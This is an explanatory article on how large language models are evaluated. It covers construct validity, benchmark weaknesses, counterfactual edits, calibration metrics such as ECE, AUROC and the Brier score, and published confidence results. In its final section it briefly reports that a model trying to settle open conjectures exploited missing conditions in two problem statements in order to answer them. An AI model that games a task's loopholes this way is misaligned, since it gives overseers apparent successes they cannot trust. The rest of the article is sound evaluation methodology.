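# Calibration, counterfactual validation and diagnostic checks in the evaluation of large language models

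## What an accuracy score leaves out

Calibration, counterfactual validation and diagnostic checks are ways of finding out whether a large language model's test score means what people take it to mean. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, which lets it answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers, customers and regulators compare LLMs largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with a rule for marking the answers. The grader, which marks the answers, may be a person, a short program that compares each answer with an answer key, or another language model, called an LLM judge.

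The usual result is an accuracy score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of a test in continuing sequences. One item shows the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and asks for the next. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer counts as an error of 1, and the average over all the items gives the score. Accuracy is the same sum turned round. With yᵢ = 1 for a right answer to item i and yᵢ = 0 for a wrong one, accuracy on N items is

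accuracy = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

An accuracy score does not show how confident the model was in each answer, which part of the question led to the answer, or whether the same question appeared in the model's training text.

The items in a test usually stand in for some ability that people care about. That ability is the target of the evaluation, which psychologists call the construct. (For a single answer, the target is whatever the answer ought to get right, such as the diagnosis that a patient's symptoms support.) *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses a well-known benchmark, GSM8K, in these terms. Its target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer short word problems from grade-school mathematics, and its grader looks for an exact match with the right number. If a model solves most of these problems, we might infer that it can reason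 mathematically, but that inference can be wrong even if the grader has marked every answer correctly. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) compares the mistake to LinkedIn puzzle games that tell players they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The games' timing may be accurate, but speed at sudoku is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before language models, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct and supports the conclusions that people draw from its scores. An employer who cares only about good work can use a block-handling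 test that predicts it without asking what the test measures. Construct validity becomes a pressing issue when no outside measure fully captures the quality being tested, as is usually the case with "reasoning" or "clinical judgement" in a language model.

Cronbach and Meehl used an imaginary case to explain the method, which is to name another way a score could arise, work out what would follow from it, and check. Scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). That figure is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X may instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may sweat over bad marks. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and .68 with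 an existing anxiety scale, but its correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible. A test of ambition should correlate with those last three, so the ambition explanation becomes hard to defend.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. One threat to validity he described is that a test may be too narrow and miss important parts of what it is meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives an example from AI in which a model does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams and people credit it with a doctor's expertise, although passing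 exams is a small part of what doctors do.

A test may also measure something outside the construct, which can lower or raise scores. Scores are too low if, for instance, a model solves a logic puzzle but makes a mistake in the complicated format required for the answer. They are too high when the wording or layout of an item reveals the answer, or when the test-taker already knows the material, like a musician whose sight-reading exam includes a piece she has practised. Language models are prone to both kinds of inflation. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer on a benchmark but is not part of what the benchmark is meant to measure, and contamination is the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data.

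Messick also thought that researchers could often learn more about a score by seeing how it changes under an experimental manipulation than by the traditional study of correlations. Such experiments are much easier to run on language models than on people. An evaluator can ask a model the same question thousands of times with one fact altered, starting afresh each time, whereas a person's first attempt may affect the second.

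Theorists still disagree about what makes a test valid. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, from the early 2000s, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that this is too strict for language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into the inner workings of models has so far identified mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, on which a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs, and benchmark scores must reflect those relations. Borsboom rejects that account because he thinks correlations, however strong, are never enough to establish validity. Evaluators can make progress without settling the dispute. For example, they can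 compare inputs and outputs to check whether a model's medical advice changes when the symptoms change, without deciding whether the model has clinical judgement.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, is the largest attempt so far to find out how well LLM benchmarks meet the psychologists' standard. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. A reviewer filled in a long questionnaire about how each paper defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

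Nearly all of the papers had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but about half of the definitions were of terms whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against an answer key was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%, while 17.1% used an LLM judge at least in part. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 32.4% compared the models with people.

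Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 100 items, a score of 80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72 to 88, so another model may score 85 only because of which questions were chosen.

These counts are approximate. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers averaged .524, which is only moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The papers also date from 2018 to 2024, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, so it describes academic practice more than the tests AI companies now run on their newest models. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be reassuring when the reported one is 16.0%.

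The review's eight closing recommendations cover contamination, reworded questions and the checking of automated scoring, among other things, but not whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Three further requirements

An accuracy score doesn't measure calibration. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one has confidence that tracks its correctness. Users can use that model's confidence to spot likely errors, whereas the other model's wrong answers look just like its right ones. The researchers checked the public technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet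 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some. The survey was informal, and they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

Graders also need calibration, because an accuracy score treats every verdict as correct and graders make mistakes. Calibrating a grader means measuring its errors against trusted human labels and correcting the reported score for them. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) shows that a ranking can depend on the marking procedure. On one set of mathematics problems, a mechanical scorer put models from the Chinese company DeepSeek 7.89 points behind models of the Qwen family. When an AI model, Codex, also ruled on a selection of the answers, DeepSeek came out 6.00 points ahead, with the same questions and the same limit on answer length. The result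 does not prove that graders in general distort rankings by this much, because 70 DeepSeek answers but only 24 Qwen answers were eligible for a second look, and a parallel comparison on a different benchmark showed no reversal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

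Counterfactual validation tests whether a model's output changes when the feature under study changes, and stays the same otherwise. The evaluator writes a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in one chosen respect, and compares the outputs. A target edit changes the feature under study, such as the symptom that decides a diagnosis, while a baseline edit, such as a paraphrase, keeps the meaning the same. The evaluator needs both because a model that answered two-option questions at random would change its answer after about half of all target edits. This might look like sensitivity to the symptoms unless the evaluator also checked paraphrases and found that the answer changed just as often.

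Diagnostic checks test for other explanations of the score, one at a time, much as Cronbach and Meehl tested for ambition as a rival explanation. The evaluator may search the training data for the test items, or hide the question to see whether the model can pick the right answer from the options alone. The list of possible explanations is open-ended, and a check that finds no problem leaves the others untested.

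### Three models with the same score

An invented example shows how a model can meet one of these requirements but not another. A medical triage test has 100 items, each describing a patient and giving a choice between going to an emergency department at once and booking an ordinary appointment, so guessing would score about 50. One patient has a headache that reached its worst within seconds and should go to the emergency department. Three models, A, B and C, each score 80 on the test.

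The testers then write a second version of every item, changing only the deciding symptom so that the correct answer reverses. The headache now builds up slowly over an afternoon, like the patient's earlier headaches, and an ordinary appointment is the right answer. The wording of the two options stays the same. The testers also run the models on the options alone, with no patient described. In the two full versions, they ask for a confidence figure with every answer.

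| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the original version | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score on the edited version | 78 | 20 | 78 |
| Score with the options only | about 50 | 80 | about 50 |
| Stated confidence | 90% on 60 items, 65% on 40 | always 80% | always 99% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, original version | 0 points | 0 points | 19 points |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, edited version | 2 points | 60 points | 21 points |

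Model A is the one a hospital would want. It got 80 items right on one version and 78 on the other, so it must have got both halves right in at least 58 of the 100 pairs (80 + 78 − 100), compared with about 25 for random guessing. Its confidence is also informative. On the original version, it was right on 54 of the 60 items with a stated confidence of 90% and 26 of the 40 with a stated confidence of 65%, so its accuracy matched its stated confidence at both levels.

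Model B's answers do not depend on the patient. B always picks the longer option, which happens to be the right one in 80 of the 100 items. The options do not change between versions, so B gives the same answers, and the 80 that were right become wrong. Its new score of 20 is far below chance, which suggests that the problem is not just a lack of medical knowledge, since that would give a score near 50. B's original 80 is what *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) calls a "lucky fit". Yet B is perfectly calibrated on the original version, because its stated confidence is always 80% and it is right 80% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time.

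Model C handles the symptoms as well as A does, and its answers change when they should. But it states 99% confidence on every item, including the 20 original items it gets wrong, so a nurse who relied on that figure would have no reason to double-check them.

Accuracy on the original test does not distinguish A, B and C. Comparing confidence with accuracy on that test reveals C's fault but not B's, while the edited version and the options-only run both reveal B's but not C's. A single measure of whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones would mark down both B and C, but only because neither varies its confidence, which has nothing to do with symptoms. If B's confidence rose with the difference in length between the two options, and a bigger difference did make the longer option more likely to be correct, B would do well on this measure while still ignoring the patient's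 symptoms.

This affects how far an evaluation can rely on calibration alone. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration should become a primary goal of both evaluation and training, and they treat confident falsehoods, uniform outputs and inappropriate refusals as forms of miscalibration. B could fairly be called badly miscalibrated too, since on the edited version it states 80% confidence and is right 20% of the time. Measuring calibration on that version would catch both B and C, but someone has to write it first and decide which symptom should settle each case, which is part of counterfactual validation.

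The edited version doesn't make the options-only run redundant either, although both reveal B's problem. The edits show that B's answers do not depend on the symptoms, and the options-only run shows what they do depend on, which the testers need to know to repair the test. Each check can also miss what the other finds. A model that relied on the patient's age and ignored the symptoms would score near 50 on the options alone, so that run would not reveal the problem. It would fail the edited version, because the edits reverse the right answers but leave the ages unchanged. Both checks could miss a model whose training data included both versions of the test. It could score 100 on each from memory and about 50 on the options alone, so detecting the problem would take a separate check for contamination.

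## How to measure whether confidence matches correctness

Measuring calibration requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer, and a correctness label of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. An evaluator compares the two across many answers, usually hundreds. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

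Most benchmarks supply the correctness label through an answer key, a program's tests or a grader whose errors need checking. The label and the confidence must refer to the same answer. If a model answers "Lyon" and the reference answer is "Paris", the label applies to "Lyon", so the evaluator needs the probability the model gave to "Lyon", not "Paris". Confidence is harder to measure than correctness because a language model expresses it in at least three ways.

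### Three signals of confidence

The first signal is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the T tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so evaluators often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.66 and a root of 0.9. The model computes these probabilities whenever it generates an answer, but many companies do not show them to customers. The product is the probability of a particular wording, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct.

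Evaluators can get a stated percentage from almost any model by asking for one. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one of four options and give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. When a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, they recorded a random option at 25% confidence, because leaving such replies out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Evaluators can also ask for confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%.

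Models also show how confident they are through behaviour, for example by hedging, declining to answer or giving different answers when asked again. An evaluator can put a number on this confidence by deducting points for wrong answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. At confidence p, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A model that passes is therefore acting as if its confidence were below that threshold.

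These signals can contradict each other. The five small models in that study, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. When they could pass on the same questions, they passed on 26.8% of them. The researchers had decided in advance that different ways of asking should produce rank correlations of at least 0.60 (1 would mean the same ordering of answers, 0 no relation). The correlations between the stated number, the rating on a five-word scale and the decision to pass ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Larger models may be more consistent, but this result is a reason not to treat the figure from one prompt as the model's confidence.

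Part of the explanation is that stated confidence and token probabilities carry different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in Gemma, a Google model, internal activity just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain.

The calibration of token probabilities also depends on the text placed before the answer when they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They varied only this text, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set,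 this change reversed whether the stated percentage or the token probability was better calibrated.

People who use a chatbot see only its text, so they rely on the percentages it states and on its behaviour, as does software that acts on the text. Token probabilities matter to developers and to systems that can read them directly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore ask evaluators to say which signal they are testing. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities may still sound certain when it is wrong.

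### Calibration error, direction and ranking

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the bins. Plotting accuracy against confidence for the same bins gives a reliability diagram. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

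Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 81% confidence and gets 89% of them right, then gives the other half at 89% confidence and gets 81% right. The model is less accurate when it is more confident, but all its answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. Narrower bins would reveal the problem, but each would hold fewer answers, which makes chance gaps between confidence and accuracy larger. Ten answers given at 75% confidence cannot include exactly 7.5 correct ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of at least 5 points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the true calibration error from a finite sample without further assumptions.

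Stated percentages make the problem worse because models favour a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. But the prompt probably matters more than the bins. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing how ECE was estimated moved the difference between the two signals by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287.

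ECE also fails to show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For that reason Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report the signed calibration gap as well. With pᵢ for the confidence in answer i and yᵢ for its correctness label, the gap is

gap = ((p₁ − y₁) + (p₂ − y₂) + … + (p_N − y_N)) / N

The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, and a positive gap means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model states 100% confidence on half its answers and 60% on the other half, and is right on 80% of each, its gap is 0 but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20.

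Neither figure shows whether confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. Triage model B, which always states 80%, has an ECE of 0, and any model could get the same result by stating its average accuracy on every question. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

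AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving model A's confidence figures would leave its AUROC unchanged, although the model would now be badly underconfident.

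### The Brier score and why honesty pays

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier = ((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²) / N

Lower is better. The squaring matters because it makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p. The expected score is

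q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is lowest when p = q. With q = 0.8, an honest 80% has an expected score of 0.16 and an exaggerated 100% has 0.20. If the evaluator used the plain distance |p − y| instead, the honest figure would cost 0.32 and the exaggerated one only 0.20, so a developer who trained a model on that measure would be teaching it to overstate its confidence.

A Brier score mixes calibration with separation, but a little algebra pulls them apart. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) traces the method to two papers on forecasting, by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1973. Take all the answers with the same stated confidence f, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is (f − a)² + a(1 − a). The first part comes from the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The second remains even when the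 two match perfectly, and it is largest when right and wrong answers are evenly mixed. Now average over all the groups, with w for each group's share of the answers and ā for overall accuracy:

Brier = Σ w(f − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Forecasters call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, so the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The formula is exact when each group contains a single confidence value and approximate when the evaluator uses wider bins. Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that other strictly proper scores split in a similar way.

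The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the average accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. A forecast gets a lower score than this benchmark only when its resolution term is larger than its reliability term.

### The triage models, measured

Model A was already calibrated on the original test. Suppose its developers improve its confidence figures without changing its answers. The figures are now 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% for the other 40, of which 23 are right. Previously, each answer had a figure of 90% or 65%.

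| | A | A, improved | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% or 65% | 95% or 57.5% | always 80% | always 99% |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.16 | 0.196 |

The AUROC of the improved A comes from comparing each of its 80 right answers with each of its 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs, and the two are tied in 57 × 3 + 23 × 17 = 562. Counting each tie as half gives 1,250 out of 1,600, or 0.78. A nurse who double-checked the 40 low-confidence answers would find 17 of the 20 mistakes, compared with 14 for the original A. With B or C, she would have to pick 40 answers at random and would find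 8 mistakes on average.

ECE gives both versions of A the same score as B, and AUROC gives B the same score as C. The Brier score ranks all four in a sensible order, but it doesn't show why C does worse than B. Comparing Brier scores between tests of different difficulty can also mislead. A model that always states 95% and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.048, far better than the improved A, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a case at the opposite extreme, where most answers were wrong. The Llama 3 model had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 42%, but its Brier score there was nearly the best among the non-English languages. Having mostly wrong answers made the uncertainty term small, and the model's confidence was low enough to keep the squared errors modest.

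The conflict between calibration and separation also appears in real data. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for adjusting image classifiers that an earlier paper had recommended because it gave the lowest calibration error. On one set of images, the adjustment cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.009 (both multiplied by 100), but the full Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On a harder set, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

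Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version in language models. They compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, after adjusting both signals for calibration. Stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%, much as B does.

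A requirement that a model be "well calibrated" should therefore name the signal and set separate thresholds for calibration and separation, since B would pass a limit on ECE alone. Kim and Kang would add the full prompt, the rule for marking answers right and the choice of bins, along with error margins for any claim that one signal performs better than another.

Hu and colleagues argue that whether to show uncertainty to users is a design decision, and that designers need a reliable confidence figure before they can make it. This is their reply to the objection that some overconfidence may be useful because users often prefer direct answers. The reply seems right, since a hospital could use such a figure to send doubtful cases to a nurse without showing it to patients.

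### When many answers are right

The measures above work best when each question has one short answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are all correct answers to "What is the capital of France?" A model may put nearly all its token probability on correct answers but divide it among these three wordings, so each one gets a low probability.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers went in the same group if each implied the other, as judged by a language model or a specialised program. They computed the entropy of the groups, −Σ s log s, where s is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread across groups. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks,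 this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on wording.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not the probability that one of them is correct, so it can't go directly into the ECE formula. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning as the confidence. If 40 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence in "Paris" is 80%.

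This share tends to be too high when the same answers are used both to pick the winner and to measure its support. If a model produces two meanings equally often, the share should be 50%, but in ten samples the larger group will contain about 62% of the answers on average, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. With this split method, ECE was no higher for any of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. However, their own analysis identifies moderately close contests in which the split method gives a share further from the value that unlimited sampling would give.

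Grouping answers by meaning introduces its own errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a question about when a television service was launched, the grouping program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so made a consistent model look unsure. A more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned a common misconception, it may repeat it in all 50 samples and get a confidence of 100%. An ECE computed from those shares would reveal the problem only if someone had marked the answers, and a user who saw only the agreement would be misled.

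Confidence is harder to check against correctness in long answers, because a biography may be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about her career. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into separate factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled fresh answers to those questions. This gives each claim its own confidence signal, but every step relies on a language model that can make mistakes. The method also leaves out qualities such as whether the biography covers what matters, and there may be no agreed way to label those as correct or incorrect.

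### Is every mismatch a kind of miscalibration?

So far, calibration has meant a match between confidence and correctness. Hu and colleagues propose using the word much more broadly, to cover four kinds of mismatch between a model's behavior and some target.

| Kind | What the evaluator examines | What it should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Repeated random choices | Probabilities given in the prompt | Choosing 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
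| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | Confidently miscounting the letters in a word |
| Distributional | The range of outputs | The range of valid answers | Giving characters from one group the same clichéd speech |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own competence, or of the value of an action | Actual success or usefulness | Spending a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

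Only the semantic kind is calibration in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues unite the four kinds by asking of any failure what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. They apply this question to a model that settles on a diagnosis too early. High confidence in the wrong diagnosis is a semantic failure. Failing to ask for more information when that would be the better choice is a metacognitive failure, and it can occur even when the model's stated confidence is suitably low. The distinction is useful because a developer who fixed only the confidence figures might leave the metacognitive failure untouched.

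Hu and colleagues consider the objection that false claims and repetitive stories are separate problems with separate remedies, such as document search for the first and more random sampling for the second. They call such remedies patches that leave the model unable to represent its own uncertainty. But they also describe their framework as diagnostic rather than causal, and the evidence they cite does not establish a shared cause. For instance, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure when asked, yet fail to produce heads at that rate when it simulates the tosses.

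The targets also differ in how easily an evaluator can establish them. The prompt fixes the right distribution for the random number, and an answer key fixes the right confidence for factual claims. There is no answer key for the proper range of children's stories, so a measured lack of variety depends on which collection of human writing the evaluator picks for comparison. Refusals raise a similar difficulty because a needless refusal isn't always a mistaken estimate. A model may decline a harmless request because it overestimated the danger, or because its developer chose to accept many needless refusals in order to prevent a few harmful answers.

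The wide sense of calibration is useful for finding failures but is a poor basis for a requirement, because a developer could claim "good calibration" from any one of the four properties, which would tell a customer very little. For example, a low ECE on factual questions is not evidence that a model writes varied stories or refuses requests sensibly.

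## How well calibrated current models are, and what that shows

In most tests published in 2026, language models were more confident than accurate. The gap ranged from about 2 points to more than 50, depending on the model and the task, so no single figure describes current models. Most of these tests used the models' stated confidence, not token probabilities.

### Fifteen models and 200 private questions

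ConfidenceBench, published by ffrench-Constant and colleagues in July 2026, uses 200 new four-option questions, which were kept private so that they could not leak into training data. Fifty are spatial puzzles, 50 are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, 50 ask about the exact words of well-known books, and 50 are "unknowable" questions about facts that nobody could work out. Fifteen models answered the whole set three times. A volunteer also answered it, with internet access and one minute per question.

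The table gives the results for the two best models, the volunteer and six others. The last column is the Brier score each would have got by stating its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
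| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly better Brier score. The difference disappears with rounding and is much smaller than the variation in either model's scores between runs. The volunteer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show more clearly that equally accurate respondents can differ in how well their confidence matches their answers' correctness. Both got about 71% of the questions right, but their Brier scores were 0.105 and 0.183, respectively.

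The last five models in the table did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking options at random and stating 25% confidence each time. That is a strange standard for a model that gets 67% of its answers right, because a random guesser is wrong three times in four but keeps its squared errors small by stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with repeating the model's average for every answer. By that standard, the confidence figures from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were better than the average, those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as good, and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were far worse.

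Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 did better at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141), though the high setting brought no further gain (0.121). Newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite was among the most recent but scored worse than some older models.

### Were the "unknowable" questions guessable?

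One of the unknowable questions is about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models typically stated 25% confidence on such questions but were right much more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence, and in the plain sense of calibration it is, because confidence was lower than accuracy.

This does not show that the models had more information than their stated confidence reflected. The prompt defined 25 as "you are guessing randomly among the 4 options", so a model that only slightly favoured one option might reasonably have stated 25. The options may also have contained clues, because someone who knows the true colour and has to invent three false ones may choose less typical colours or put the right answer in one position too often. A model might also have learned what colour such kiosks usually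 are, in which case the question is not really unknowable.

The volunteer got 14 of these 50 questions right (28%), which is close to chance. So the answers were probably not obvious to a person in a minute, but a model may detect fainter patterns. Shuffling the options and running the models without the questions would help to separate these explanations. If the models still did well with the questions hidden, the test would be flawed.

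### Predicting success before starting

Before starting a task, a model can also forecast whether it will succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces using differential equations. The model had to estimate its chance of settling each conjecture and list only those with a chance of at least 50%. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 for about three weeks, with web search and computing tools.

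The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three did not pose a clear true-or-false question, and two were missing conditions, which the model had exploited to answer them. The model settled 9 of the other 87 with proofs or counterexamples in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its success rate was 10.3%, compared with an average forecast of 61.7%.

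| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by forecasting 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.714, so a problem the model settled had a higher forecast than one it failed to settle about 71% of the time. The AUROC can be good when the Brier score is poor because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. The model settled 3 of the 61 problems with forecasts below 70% and 6 of the other 26. A mathematician could replace the forecasts with those rates, 5% and 23%, to make them better calibrated while keeping much of the ranking. She should still start with the problems the model rated highest, but without expecting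 most of them to work out.

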